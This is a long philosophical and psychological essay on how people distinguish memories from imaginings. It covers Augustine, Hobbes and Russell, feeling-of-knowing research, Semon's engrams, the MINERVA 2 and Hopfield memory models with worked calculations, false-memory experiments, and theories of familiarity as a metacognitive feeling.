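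Augustine discussed this experience of rejecting wrong answers in *The Confessions of St. Augustin In Thirteen Books*, written around AD 400. He began with the woman in the Gospel of Luke who loses a coin and searches for it with a lamp. She could not have found the coin if she had not remembered it, because she would not have known it was the right one. Augustine had often lost things himself, and when people asked him "Is this it?" about one object after another, he said no until they offered him the thing he was looking for. The coin was out of the woman's sight, but she still had an image of it in her memory and recognised it by that image.

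A forgotten name is a harder case, because this time the loss is in the memory. We see a man we know but cannot remember his name, and we reject the other names that occur to us until we recognise the right one. Augustine suggested that we had not lost the whole memory. We are used to thinking of the man and his name together, so when only one comes to mind, we notice that the other is missing. If somebody else tells us the name, we accept it as the one we had forgotten, not as new. If we had forgotten it entirely, we could neither search for it nor recognise it when we heard it.

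Only the forgotten name helps Hobbes. The woman's image of her coin is intact, so her memory need not be missing anything. Someone who has forgotten a name is missing something specific, and he can reject wrong names without being able to produce the right one. This is a good answer to the objection that nobody can notice that a part is missing without already having it. He may well have the name, in the sense that a trace of it affects which candidates feel right, even though he can't recall it.

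Comparing a memory with what it is missing is less successful as an account of how people know that they are remembering. When we try to recall the name of a man standing in front of us, we already know that he has one, so we have independent reason to believe that there is something to find. A novelist inventing a name for a character also rejects one candidate after another, and may feel that the one she settles on was right all along. Martin and Deutscher's painter, who is remembering a farmhouse he thinks he has imagined, may have rejected several shapes for it and put this down to taste. Having an outline with gaps doesn't show that someone is remembering either, since a novelist can also imagine a street plan with some of the shops left blank.

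Gaps in a memory can also disappear. Hobbes wrote in *De Corpore* that in dreams, invented parts replace those that time has worn away. If this also happens in waking memory, the person remembering will find nothing missing and get no warning that some of the memory is invented.

### The feeling of knowing

Psychologists call cases like the forgotten name the *feeling of knowing*, a person's sense that he has something in memory although he cannot recall it at the moment. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, reported two experiments on it, with 22 and 16 people. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) call this the first empirical research on the subject and describe the method. Participants try to answer general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. When they cannot recall an answer, they judge whether they would recognise it. They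 then take a multiple-choice test, with options such as Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. Hart found that the feeling was a "relatively accurate indicator" of what people had in memory, because it predicted which answers they would recognise.

Hart thought that people have a memory monitor, which detects whether an item is in memory without retrieving it. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares such a monitor to the directory on a computer disk, which lets a user see that a file exists without opening it. Hart pointed out that a monitor would save people from searching for things that are not there. It would also help Hobbes's account, since people could learn directly that their memory holds something missing from their present image.

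Koriat argues that people judge whether they know something from the fragments that come to mind when they try to recall it, such as a letter of the word or a related fact, and not through any such monitor. They feel that they know the answer only if a lot comes to mind easily. On this view, they have no access to the missing item and cannot tell directly which fragments are correct.

Blake's 1973 experiment, which Koriat discusses at length, shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. Participants memorised three letters, such as LBN, and later tried to report them. Those who did not get all three right judged whether they would recognise the string. They said yes 32% of the time when they had recalled no letters correctly, and 73% when they had recalled two. But Blake made everyone report three letters, guessing if necessary, and counted only the correct ones, so his result cannot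 show whether people's feeling that they would recognise the string depends on how much they recall or on how much they recall *correctly*. If it depends on correctness, we still need to know how people can tell which letters are right. Even the 32% is hard to interpret, because people who got no letters right had still produced three wrong ones, which may have encouraged them to say yes.

Koriat used a different design, in which participants memorised four letters, such as TLBN, and then reported as many or as few as they could remember. Everyone judged whether they would recognise the string, including people who had already recalled it perfectly, because Koriat did not want to assume that they knew they were right. If people go by how much comes to mind, wrong letters should strengthen their feeling that they would recognise the string, just as correct letters do, whereas wrong letters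 should make no difference to a monitor that detects the real string. Koriat concluded that the results of three experiments count against direct access to a monitor.

Koriat argues that the feeling has some accuracy, even though people cannot tell good fragments from bad, because most of what they retrieve is correct. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a woman faces 100 questions. An answer comes to mind for 50 of them, and 40 of those answers are right. She predicts that she will know an answer next week whenever anything comes to mind now. If the same things come to mind next week, 80% of her positive predictions will be correct, and so will all of her negative ones. But if the questions are deceptive, like asking for the capital of Australia, which many people think is Sydney, 50 answers might again come to mind with only 10 of them right. Then only 20% of her positive predictions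 would be correct.

Experiments have found this pattern. In 1976 Koriat asked people to match English words with words from unrelated languages. A stronger feeling of knowing went with better accuracy on items that most people got right, and with worse accuracy on items that most people got wrong. *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing* (Koriat, 1995) sorted general-knowledge questions by how often they brought any answer to mind and how often that answer was correct. The feeling of knowing was stronger for questions that more often brought an answer to mind, regardless of whether people could later recognise the right one. Where most of the answers were wrong, a stronger feeling either did not predict later recognition or went with worse recognition.

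According to Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), the familiarity of the question influences the feeling early on, and the fragments influence it later. In *Metamemory*, Koriat (1998) describes all of this as relying on rules of thumb that usually work, and warns that people tend to trust the feeling even when it is wrong.

The evidence therefore favours inference from fragments over access to the missing item. The missing item still matters, because the correct fragments are usually surviving pieces of it. People also still have *privileged access* in the modest sense that they have information about their own states, such as having the letters T and L in mind, that an outsider who sees only the same question lacks.

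These experiments give the outline reply some support. A participant who remembers only T and L can tell that two letters are missing, without knowing which, because he knows that every string had four. But he knows the length from the task, and he knows he has seen this string because the experimenter showed it to him a moment ago. No participant had to decide whether something that came to mind was a memory or an invention, which is the judgment the painter gets wrong.

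### Russell's problem

Russell stated the difficulty in its most general form. People take their memory images to be copies of past experiences, yet they often know that the copies are imperfect. He quoted the psychologist A. Wohlgemuth, who wrote in 1917 that if we look at a red nose and call up an image of it a little later, we notice at once how unlike the original the image is. But the perception is over by the time the image exists. To find fault with the image, we would seem to need a better copy of the nose, and if we had one, we would use it instead. Someone who thinks his image is a good likeness has the same problem, because he has not compared it with the original either.

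Russell thought that people could judge their images of the past without having some imageless knowledge to check them against. In his view, our confidence in an image must rest on some feature of the image itself, and he thought this feature was familiarity rather than clarity. When we are tired, we may picture a friend's face vividly but horribly distorted, and we distrust the image although nothing in it is vague. The distorted face is also a problem for Hobbes, since it may have all its parts.

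Comparing the image with a second memory of the same scene does not solve the problem. If a man judges one image to be a memory because it falls short of a second, he must also take the second to be a memory. If he can do this only by finding that it falls short of a third, he will never finish. He can stop once he recognises some memory without a comparison, but then he has another way of recognising memories that Hobbes has not described.

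The word "compare" has several meanings here, and Russell's objection is not equally strong against all of them. Nobody can compare a memory with the original experience, and Hobbes should have been especially ready to admit this. *Hobbes on Motion, Time, and the Structure of the Present Moment* (Holden, 2026) explains that he believed only present things exist, and that past things have their being "in the Memory onely". The visitor can go back to the city, and Wohlgemuth can look at the nose again, but each will then be comparing his image with a new perception. That comparison is an excellent test of whether the image is accurate, but it can't show whether the visitor got the image from his earlier visit or from a guidebook.

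People constantly compare one memory with another. Someone may realise that he cannot have met a friend in Paris in March, because he remembers spending all of March at home with a broken leg. This can expose a mistake or give a doubtful memory some support, but only if he is entitled to rely on the other memory. Two memories of a childhood holiday may agree perfectly because both come from the same family story.

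We can also compare a memory with an expectation, and this answers Russell's question as he asked it. We can know that a copy is imperfect without having a better one, as long as we know what the originals are like. If you picture your friend's face and the image has no ears, you know that the image is incomplete because you know that your friend has ears. But a face you have just invented may have no ears either, so you cannot tell from an incomplete image that you are remembering.

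Augustine's example of rejecting wrong names does not fit any of these descriptions well. A person who cannot recall a man's name has no original to consult and no second memory of the name, and he often cannot say what he expects except that it is a name. He still knows that "Peter" is wrong. Perhaps some process in him compares "Peter" with a trace he cannot call up, and he is aware only of the result.

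## Comparing a present item with what is stored

A man who rejects "Peter" as the name he has forgotten may be comparing it with a trace he cannot call up. This comparison needs a present item, a store of traces, and a process that measures how well they agree. It can work without the original experience returning, even as a memory image. The process produces a *match signal*, a number that is high when the item closely resembles something in the store. The man could then treat a high number as evidence that he has met the item before.

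Hobbes's account leads to a regress because someone who compares two memory images must already know that one of them is a memory. A matching process avoids this because it runs over whatever the store holds, without having to recognise any of it as a memory. But the store also holds traces of stories, photographs and daydreams.

### Semon and the sculptor's house

Richard Semon, a German zoologist, proposed a theory of this kind in two books published in 1904 and 1909. He coined the word "engram" for what a stimulus leaves behind, and held that each experience leaves its own engram, even when it repeats an earlier one. Schacter, Eich and Tulving (1978), in *Richard Semon's Theory of Memory*, argue that he anticipated much modern research, although hardly any psychologists had read him.

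According to Semon, part of an earlier situation is enough to revive the whole engram. The revived impression then runs alongside the new one, which he called *homophony*, or sounding together. The person recognises the thing if the two impressions agree, and notices a difference if they disagree in places. In *The Mneme*, Semon (1921) gives the example of a conductor who knows a work by heart and notices at once when a part comes in early.

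The comparison need not be conscious. Semon described someone too absorbed in a problem to listen to a familiar piano piece in the next room, who still gives a start when the player makes a mistake. He also described throwing stones for a fox terrier and then only pretending to throw. After a few false starts, the dog ran only when it saw a stone leave his hand. Semon took this as a sign that the dog's nervous system was comparing the new event with the old ones, but he refused to infer that the dog had a feeling of recognition.

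Semon, in *Mnemic Psychology*, compares homophony to tracing a curve on tissue paper and laying it over another curve. Where the two agree there is a single line, and where they differ a second line stands out. He also describes walking in a district he had never visited, seeing a house and thinking, "This is known to me. I have seen this house before." He could not remember where or when. He later learned that a well-known sculptor lived there, and recalled seeing a photograph of the house in an art journal years earlier.

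Semon used this as an example of successful recognition, and it was successful in that his impression of the house matched an engram. But he had not seen the house before, and he could not tell from the match whether the engram came from a house or a photograph.

Schacter and his co-authors find Semon's idea of homophony somewhat vague. They also complain that he had no account of forgetting, a word that hardly appears in either book. He therefore left open what happens to a match when the engram has lost half its detail.

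### A model with numbers

The psychologist Douglas Hintzman built a computer model of memory, MINERVA 2, that answers this question. In *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model* (1986), he credits Semon with what was apparently the first full theory of this type.

In the model, an experience is a list of features, each with the value +1, −1 or 0, where 0 means the feature is undetermined. Learning copies the list into a new trace. Forgetting randomly changes some of the trace's values to 0. A faded trace is therefore a list with gaps, which is closer to Hobbes's city with missing streets than to Hume's loss of force.

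To test an item, the model compares it with every trace at once. Hintzman calls the item the *probe*. Its similarity to trace *i* is

*S*(*i*) = Σⱼ *P*(*j*) × *T*(*i*, *j*) / *N*ᵣ

where *P*(*j*) is feature *j* of the probe, *T*(*i*, *j*) is the same feature of the trace, and *N*ᵣ is the number of features that are not 0 in both. Similarity is 1 for a perfect match, −1 for an exact opposite, and about 0 for an unrelated trace. The model then cubes each similarity and adds up the results:

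*A*(*i*) = *S*(*i*)³

*I* = Σᵢ *A*(*i*)

The total, *I*, is the *echo intensity*, which Hintzman describes as "a kind of familiarity signal". Cubing gives close matches much more influence. Without it, four traces with a similarity of 0.2 would add as much to the total as one with a similarity of 0.8. Cubing turns these values into 0.008 and 0.512, so it takes 64 of the weaker traces to equal the stronger one.

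Consider a probe with eight features. One trace comes from a real encounter with the same item but has lost four features. Another comes from a different item that happens to resemble the probe:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | |
| Faded trace of the same item | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 4/8 = 0.5 |
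| Trace of a similar item | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | (5 − 3)/8 = 0.25 |

The faded trace contributes 0.5³, or 0.125. Intact, it would have contributed 1, so losing half the features has removed seven-eighths of the signal. But a probe that resembles nothing in the store would give a total of about 0, so even a badly degraded trace can provide evidence of a past encounter.

Suppose the person has never met the probe, but has met eight other items that each resemble it as much as the one in the bottom row does. Each contributes 0.25³, or about 0.0156, so the eight together contribute 0.125, exactly what the faded trace contributed. Someone who has only the total cannot tell whether it came from one old encounter with this item or from resemblance to many others.

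Eight features are too few for a realistic memory, because an unrelated trace would agree with at least six of them about 14% of the time. We can instead give each item 100 features and add 1,000 unrelated traces to the store. Their accidental resemblances to the probe mostly cancel, but they leave noise with a standard deviation of about 0.12. A fresh trace contributes 1, about eight times the noise, so the person will almost never miss it. A trace that has lost half its features contributes only 0.125, about as much as the noise. If the criterion is halfway between the averages for new and faded items, the person will accept about 70% of the faded items and 30% of the new ones. Matching is therefore as vulnerable to fading as Hume's force and vivacity, and the problem gets worse as the store fills.

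An item's resemblance to many stored items can remain detectable after the memory of any one of them has faded. Hintzman describes experiments in which people learned to sort dot patterns into categories. The patterns in each category were distortions of a single prototype, which nobody saw during training. Immediately afterwards, people classified the training patterns better than the prototypes. After a delay of up to several weeks, they often did equally well on both, or better on the prototypes. Psychologists had inferred that people form a separate memory of the prototype, but MINERVA 2 reproduces the result by storing only the training patterns.

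### Words that nobody read out

Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, produced the same kind of error with ordinary words. They read lists of words to students, such as *bed*, *rest*, *awake*, *tired* and *dream*. The words in each list were all strongly associated with a word missing from it, in this case *sleep*. In the first experiment, 36 students heard six lists of 12 words and, after each list, wrote down the words they could remember. They wrote down the missing word 40% of the time.

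The students then took a recognition test. They judged 86% of the words from the lists and 84% of the missing words to be old. They also accepted 21% of words with a weaker relation to the lists, but only 2% of unrelated words. They said they were sure about 58% of the missing words, compared with 75% of the words they had heard.

In a second experiment, 30 students heard 16 lists of 15 words. When they judged a word old, they also said whether they remembered hearing it or just knew that it had been on a list. For lists they had tried to recall, they claimed to remember hearing 58% of the words missing from the lists and 57% of the words they had heard.

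Matching explains this pattern well. *Sleep* resembles most of the words on its list, so its total is high even though it was not on the list. A weakly related word has a lower total, and an unrelated word has a total close to zero.

Another explanation is that the students thought of *sleep* while they were listening. Benton Underwood had proposed in 1965 that people falsely recognise words because they silently make such associations. On his account, the students did have a trace of *sleep*, but it came from their own thinking. The results above do not settle which explanation is right, and both may be. In either case, the students made an error of commission even though the matching process worked correctly.

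The small difference in confidence suggests that the students had some information that distinguished the words they had heard from those they had not, though it was far from enough to prevent the error.

### Hopfield networks

MINERVA 2 keeps each trace separate. The network that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982 holds all its traces in the same connections, and it can settle into states that nobody stored.

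A Hopfield network has *N* units, each of which is either +1 or −1. A pattern is a setting of all the units. Each pair of units is connected by a weight. To store a pattern, we multiply the values of the two units in each pair, divide by *N*, and add the result to the pair's weight. Two units that have the same value in most of the stored patterns therefore end up with a positive weight between them.

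To recall a pattern, we start the network with a damaged version of it. We pick a unit at random, multiply the value of every other unit by the weight that connects it to the chosen one, and add up the results. If the sum is positive, we set the chosen unit to +1, and if it is negative, to −1. We repeat this with other units until no unit changes. If the network does not hold too many patterns, it will usually settle into the stored pattern closest to where it started.

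The *energy* of a state measures how badly the units fit their weights:

*E* = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *s*ᵢ *s*ⱼ

Here *s*ᵢ is the value of unit *i*, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight between units *i* and *j*. An update never raises the energy, so the network eventually reaches a state where changing any single unit would not lower it.

Energy is also a match signal. If we write out the weights in terms of the stored patterns, the formula becomes

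*E* = −(*N*/2) × Σ *S*²

where *S* is the similarity between the present state and each stored pattern, calculated as in MINERVA 2. The main difference is that Hopfield's formula squares the similarities and Hintzman's cubes them. A stored pattern has a similarity of 1 to itself and about 0 to unrelated patterns, so its energy is about −0.5*N*.

Three unrelated stored patterns can be combined into a mixture by giving each unit the value that most of them have there. On average, all three agree at a quarter of the units, and two agree at the rest. The mixture therefore matches each pattern at three-quarters of the units and differs at one-quarter, which gives a similarity of 0.5. Its energy is about −(*N*/2) × 3 × 0.25, or −0.375*N*. The mixture is also stable, because the weights push each unit towards the majority value it already has. A network can therefore settle into this state although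 nobody stored it.

No criterion based on energy can tell a stored pattern from its exact reverse. Reversing every unit changes the sign of both *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ, so their product stays the same and the energy is still −0.5*N*. Hintzman's model can tell them apart because the cube of −1 is −1, which he gives as one advantage of cubing. Cubing also makes the mixture easier to reject, because the mixture's total is then 0.375 of the stored pattern's, compared with 0.75 for squaring.

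### Telling learned states from spurious ones

Researchers call a stable state that nobody stored a *spurious* state. An observer using only energy would need to set the criterion between −0.5*N*, the energy of a stored pattern, and −0.375*N*, the energy of a mixture of three, to exclude the mixture. Accidental resemblances between the patterns would make both values vary.

Robins and McCallum (2004), in *A robust method for distinguishing between learned and spurious attractors*, examined how the energy is spread over the units. In the ideal case, each unit in a stored pattern contributes −0.5. In a mixture of three, the units on which all three patterns agree contribute −0.75 and the others contribute −0.25. Robins and McCallum sorted these contributions and took the ratio of the least stable tenth of the units to the most stable tenth. In the ideal case, this ratio is 1 for a stored pattern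 and one-third for the mixture. The mixture fits some of its weights very well and others only barely, and the ratio reflects this unevenness while the total energy does not.

They tested this on networks of 32 units and found that the ratio differed significantly between learned and spurious states. But when McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2025) repeated the work in *Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability*, they found that the best cut-off varied from one network to another. The method also cannot detect a reversed pattern, because reversing all the units leaves each unit's contribution unchanged.

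In *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024), McAlister and his co-authors studied a harder case. They created 20 prototype patterns for a network of 256 units and made 100 distorted copies of each by flipping every unit with a probability of 0.2. They then stored only the 2,000 copies. A network of *N* units of this kind can recall only about 0.138*N* unrelated patterns, or about 35 here, and beyond that limit it suddenly loses nearly all of them. None of the 2,000 copies was stable, but the prototypes were, even though the network had never received them. The paper explains that many related patterns can collapse into one strong state that represents them all.

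They nevertheless found that simple programs could sort learned, prototype and spurious states by their energy contributions, often more accurately than the ratio did. They trained these programs on states from 10 networks and tested them on 100 others, so the features that separate the states are not specific to one network.

This is a problem for premise 3 if the premise means that no feature is more common among memories than among inventions. However, the researchers had to tell the programs which training states were which. A person learning this for himself would also need some way to find out which of his memories were real, often enough to learn from.

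A designer can also build in a marker deliberately. In *An Internal Mechanism for Detecting Parasite Attractors in a Hopfield Network*, Gascuel and colleagues gave each pattern a check code during learning, computed from the rest of the pattern like the last digit of a bank card number. When the network settles into a mixture of patterns, the code usually doesn't match the rest of the state. None of these systems comes closer to Holland's "memory indicator". But somebody has to attach the code at the time of the experience, and the code shows only that the network stored the pattern, which could itself be fictional.

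### Familiarity without recall

A system needs to store much less to recognize something it has met before than to reproduce it. *Dynamics and robustness of familiarity memory* (2007) notes that a yes-or-no answer is a single bit of information, whereas recall has to restore the whole pattern.

We can calculate how many patterns a Hopfield network can recognize. Suppose a network of *N* units stores *M* random patterns and receives a new one. The new pattern will be slightly similar to each stored pattern by chance, and the sum of the squared similarities has a standard deviation of √(2*M*)/*N*. For a pattern the network has stored, the sum is higher by about 1. If we class a pattern as stored when its sum is above the midpoint between the averages for new and stored patterns, 99% accuracy requires those averages to be about 4.65 standard deviations apart, so *M* can be at most about 0.023*N*².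 A network of 1,000 units can therefore recognize about 23,000 patterns, compared with the 138 it can recall.

So a network can store far too many patterns to recall any of them and still reliably signal that each one is familiar. If human memory works at all like this, a person could have good evidence that he has encountered something even when he can no longer recall its details. However, the calculation assumes that the patterns are unrelated. Related patterns, like the words on Roediger and McDermott's lists, raise the totals of new items that resemble them.

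*Model of Familiarity Discrimination in the Perirhinal Cortex* (Bogacz, Brown and Giraud-Carrier, 2001) proposes that the brain has a specialised network for judging familiarity. Damage to the perirhinal cortex, a region of the temporal lobe, impairs the ability to tell familiar objects from new ones. In monkeys, about a quarter of the neurons there respond strongly to a new object but only weakly or briefly when the monkey sees it again. The difference appears within a tenth of a second.

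Their example of how such a network can work is a single model neuron with six inputs, each with a weight of 1. The neuron fires if the weights of its active inputs add up to more than 3.25. A new pattern activates inputs 1, 2 and 5. The total is 3, so the neuron does not fire, which marks the pattern as new. The model then raises the weights of the active inputs by one-sixth and lowers the others by the same amount. When the pattern returns, the total is 3.5 and the neuron fires. The neuron cannot reproduce the pattern, but its firing indicates that the pattern has appeared before.

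The same neuron can also be wrong. Suppose it next learns a pattern that activates inputs 1, 2 and 6. If it then receives a third pattern, with inputs 1, 2 and 4, the total is about 3.33. The neuron fires even though the third pattern is new, because that pattern shares two inputs with each of the others. The full model reduces such mistakes by taking a majority vote of many neurons with different weights.

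Bogacz and his co-authors found that the simulated neurons behave much like the recorded ones. This makes the proposal plausible, but other networks can make similar calculations. The finding also does not explain how the signal reaches a person's judgement or what that feels like. The same question arises for some language models, which have internal signals for names they know.

### Why recall is harder

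A close match shows that the present item is like something in the store. To conclude that a particular event happened, a person must also rule out that many partial resemblances produced the match, and that the matching trace came from a photograph, a story or his own thoughts. The spread of the match across stored traces can help rule out partial resemblances, as it did for Robins and McCallum. It can't show where a trace came from, because the photograph of the sculptor's house left as genuine a trace as the house would have.

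When someone shows you a face, the face does not depend on what you have stored. A stranger's face is unlikely to match one of your traces in every detail, so a very close match is good evidence that you have seen the face, or a picture of it, before. In free recall, the item comes from your own store. It will match the store whether it is an accurate memory or a mixture of traces, so the match is much weaker evidence.

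A Hopfield network recalls a pattern by lowering its energy until it settles, so its final state has low energy even if it started from random values. Energy can distinguish an old pattern from a new one before the network settles, but does so much less well afterwards, because the network has already pulled the new pattern towards something familiar. *Dynamics and robustness of familiarity memory* likewise reports a familiarity signal that fades very quickly after the model receives a pattern.

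MINERVA 2 has the same problem. To recall something, the model adds up the features of all the traces, giving more weight to those that best match the cue. If several traces match about equally well, the answer is a blend of them. Probing memory again with the blend would be a poor check, because the blend resembles the traces that produced it.

Roediger and McDermott's students may have had this difficulty. In the second experiment, they tried to recall half the lists and did arithmetic after the others. On the recognition test, they accepted 72% of the missing words from the arithmetic lists and 81% from the lists they had tried to recall. For words they had heard, the figures were 65% and 79%. Trying to recall a list seems to have made them more likely to accept both kinds of word, perhaps because writing down *sleep* left a new trace that matched *sleep* on the test.

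Matching can still help with some memory images, because a match is uninformative only when the image came from the trace it matches. Semon described meeting a person without recognising him, then thinking back to the meeting hours later and suddenly feeling that he had seen the face before. That image came from the recent meeting, so its match with an older trace was independent evidence of an earlier encounter.

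This explains why Martin and Deutscher's painter is worse than his parents at telling that his picture comes from memory. They compare it with their own memories of the farm, which had no part in producing it, so the match is strong evidence that he once saw the place. The painter's own trace helped to produce the picture, and he would expect anything he made up to match his ideas as well. If he found an old photograph of the farm before he started painting, it might seem familiar and make him wonder why, but afterwards it could seem familiar just because he had painted the scene.

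## The feeling of familiarity

Someone who passes an acquaintance in the street may feel that he knows the face from somewhere, without being aware of a number that measures how well it matches his memory. Russell thought that the same feeling leads people to trust some of their mental images and distrust others. His view still has defenders, although he held that familiarity alone cannot tell anyone about the past.

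### Familiarity and pastness

In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Russell paired familiarity with a sense of pastness, which people use to place an image roughly in time. Based on both feelings, they form a belief that Russell expressed as "this happened".

Familiarity comes in degrees, and one part of an image can feel more familiar than another. If you picture a friend and the mouth feels more familiar than the eyes, you will trust your image of the mouth more, without needing a better copy of the face to check it against.

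He was less definite about pastness. He thought there might be a specific feeling of it, especially for things that have only just ended, as when you notice that a clock has been striking. His explanation for older events also relied on context. People usually remember more of the surroundings of a recent event, and they often work out when something happened from its relation to other things they remember.

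Russell then conceded that a horse returning to its stable may feel that the place is familiar, but presumably does not judge that it has been there before. The hero of Turgenev's novel *Smoke* has a nagging sense that something around him recalls his past, but takes a long time to trace it to the smell of heliotrope. Russell concluded that familiarity alone gives "no knowledge as to the past". The judgement that one has met a thing before comes from reflection. His theory is therefore incomplete, and Russell admitted that he could not yet explain what causes a person to go from "this is familiar" to the belief that "this happened".

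The feeling of pastness has had fewer supporters than familiarity. Kind (2022) reports in *The feeling of familiarity* that the philosopher Alex Byrne dismissed it as a "dubious invention". Kind thinks the feeling exists but that imaginings can have it too. When she imagines her grandparents' wedding, which took place long before she was born, her grandfather still has the eye he later lost to cancer, her grandmother's hair is red, and the guests wear old-fashioned clothes. The scene feels remote and past. Perhaps it feels that way only because she knows when the wedding happened, but anyone who relied on the feeling to identify memories would still have to count this scene as one.

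### Familiarity as an attitude

Teroni keeps familiarity but drops pastness. He distinguishes the content of a mental state, or what it is about, from the attitude a person takes towards that content. Believing that Conakry is the capital of Guinea and supposing it for the sake of argument are different attitudes towards the same content. Remembering is another such attitude, and on Teroni's view, taking it towards a fact or scene consists in that fact or scene feeling familiar.

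The feeling of familiarity would explain why people accept some of the things that come to mind. If you are searching for the capital of Guinea and "Conakry" feels familiar, you settle on it. Facts can feel familiar as easily as faces or scenes, so Teroni's account covers many kinds of memory. It also allows for two kinds of mistake, because the content of a memory and the attitude of remembering can occur separately. An invented scene may feel familiar because it resembles something the person has met before. A real memory may also come to mind without feeling familiar, which is how Teroni explains Martin and Deutscher's painter.

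This identifies what the painter lacks but doesn't explain why. Teroni says only that some memories lack the feeling "for whatever reason", and a full explanation would have to include what normally produces it.

Teroni connects the feeling with *fluency*, the ease with which something is perceived or brought to mind. He compares familiarity with an emotion. When a remark makes you angry, your brain has assessed how new it is, how much it matters to you and how well you can cope with it, but you experience only that the remark is offensive. In the same way, the brain registers that a content was easy to process and combines this with other information, and the person simply finds the content familiar. Teroni denies that people notice this ease and conclude that they must have met the thing before, since his immediacy constraint rules out such an inference.

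He also notes that familiarity is mildly pleasant, varies in strength and, like many emotions, wears off with repetition. For example, the thought that Napoleon crossed the Alps "may not feel like much" to a historian of the Napoleonic wars, who has had it hundreds of times.

The historian is a problem for Teroni's account, though. He can tell at once that he is remembering this fact and not making it up, and he is surer of it than someone who last heard it at school. If he feels hardly any familiarity, he can't be relying on that feeling. Most people know their own address in the same way.

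Kind discusses a similar case from the psychologists Bruce Whittlesea and Lisa Williams. Regular customers seldom get a feeling of familiarity from their waiter while he is serving them, but they may if they meet him on a bus in ordinary clothes. Whittlesea and Williams proposed that the feeling arises largely from a mismatch between what people expect and what they experience. On the bus, the customer expects strangers and finds one of the faces surprisingly easy to take in. If this is right, familiarity is most noticeable when a person has not yet worked out how he knows something. It could help people identify a half-forgotten scene as a memory, but it does not explain well how they identify the memories they use every day.

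### Making new words feel old

The psychologist Larry Jacoby and his colleagues proposed that familiarity comes from an attribution. Reading a word makes it easier to read the next time, and if the reader attributes this ease to having seen the word before, the word feels familiar. Higham and Vokey (2000), in *Judgment heuristics and recognition memory*, point out that this is a reasonable way to judge, because people do process words they have seen before more easily than new ones. But it should mislead them whenever something else makes a word easy to read.

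Jacoby and Whitehouse tested this in 1989. Participants saw a list of words, then judged whether each word on a recognition test was old or new. Just before each test word appeared, a word flashed on the screen. Sometimes it was the same word (*table* before *table*) and sometimes it was a different one (*sugar* before *table*). For some participants, the flash was too short to identify the word, and the experimenters did not tell them there would be a flash. For others, it was long enough to read.

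Flashing a word that matched the test word made people more likely to call the test word old if the flash was short, but less likely if it was long. Jacoby and Whitehouse explained that a matching flash makes the test word easier to read in both cases. People who have not identified the flashed word attribute this ease to the study list. People who have identified it attribute the ease to the flash and overcorrect, so even words from the list seem less familiar than they should.

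When the flash matched a new word, people wrongly called the word old 36% of the time after a short flash and 24% of the time after a long one. In a second experiment, the difference was much smaller, at 26% and 21%.

It is doubtful that the short flashes worked unconsciously. Bernstein and Welch, in *Awareness, False Recognition, and the Jacoby-Whitehouse Effect*, obtained the same pattern of results and found that people could judge far better than chance whether a short flash had matched the test word. According to Higham and Vokey, Joordens and Merikle told all their participants about the flashes and still found the reversal. The effect seems to depend on whether people have an obvious explanation for the ease, which a barely visible flash does not give them.

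Higham and Vokey's own first experiment complicates this explanation. They showed 27 students 74 words and then tested them on those words and 74 new ones. Each test word followed a flash of the same word, lasting about 20 or 50 milliseconds, and the students tried to name the flashed word before judging the test word. They were more inclined to call the test word old when they had named the flashed word, though they should have been less inclined if naming it gave them another explanation for the ease. For words from the original 74 that followed a 20-millisecond flash, students answered "old" 77% of the time when they had named the flashed word and 66% when they had not.

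Higham and Vokey suggest that the students took their success at naming the flashed word as a sign that they had studied it. In the next experiment the flashes lasted about 15 or 250 milliseconds, which made it obvious that success depended on the length of the flash. Students who named the flashed word were now less likely to call the test word old, as Jacoby and Whitehouse would have predicted. People evidently rely both on how easy a word is to read and on some idea, which they may never put into words, of what makes words easy to read.

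Whittlesea (1993) concludes in *Illusions of Familiarity* that feelings of familiarity arise from an unconscious inference about the source of fluency, not directly from memory. This is compatible with Teroni's view, since he rules out only a conscious inference, and an unconscious one can still feel immediate.

### A feeling about one's own thinking

Several philosophers now describe the experience of remembering as a *metacognitive feeling*, a feeling produced when the mind monitors its own processes. Such a feeling differs from a deliberate judgement about those processes. If you are asked a hard geography question, you might make a judgement by recalling that you once studied the region and reasoning that you should be able to find the answer. Or you might just feel that you know the answer, which is the "feeling of knowing" that Hart and Koriat studied.

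Perrin, Michaelian and Sant'Anna (2020), in *The Phenomenology of Remembering Is an Epistemic Feeling*, observe that psychologists usually connect such quick feelings with familiarity and treat recollection as a slower, more explicit process. They argue that recollection has a quick feeling of its own, which they call the feeling of pastness, though it is much richer than Russell's. Typically, the person who has it senses that the event is past, that he experienced it himself, that his present image comes from that experience, and that the event happened on one particular occasion.

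Perrin and colleagues illustrate the part about causes with an example from the philosopher Jérôme Dokic. He seems to remember flying on Concorde as a young child, but the memory comes from his parents telling him about the flight several years later. Most people would say something is wrong with this memory, even though the flight took place. Perrin and colleagues think this is because remembering normally comes with a sense that the present image derives from the experience itself.

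Perrin and colleagues rely on one of Whittlesea's experiments to argue that the feeling comes from monitoring. Participants read a list of words. Later they judged whether each word in a test was neutral or pleasant, and then whether it had been on the list. They rated the words they had read as more pleasant than the others, and more often judged them to have been on the list. Perrin and colleagues take this to show that the same ease of processing can make a word feel pleasant or feel like part of the past, depending on what the person is trying to decide. They use the result against the philosopher Jordi Fernández, who holds that a memory feels past because its content includes the claim that a past experience caused it. It is hard to see why such content should also make a word pleasant.

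The experiment is good evidence that people interpret ease differently in different tasks, but weaker evidence for a distinct feeling with all four parts. The participants were recognising single words, and a plain sense of familiarity would have been enough for that. *The Subjective Experience of Autobiographical Remembering*, a 2024 review, reports growing interest in the feelings people have while retrieving memories of their own lives.

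Other metacognitive feelings concern what a person can do. The feeling of knowing, for example, encourages him to keep trying to recall a name. The feeling of pastness concerns something he has already brought to mind, so it is closer to what the painter needed.
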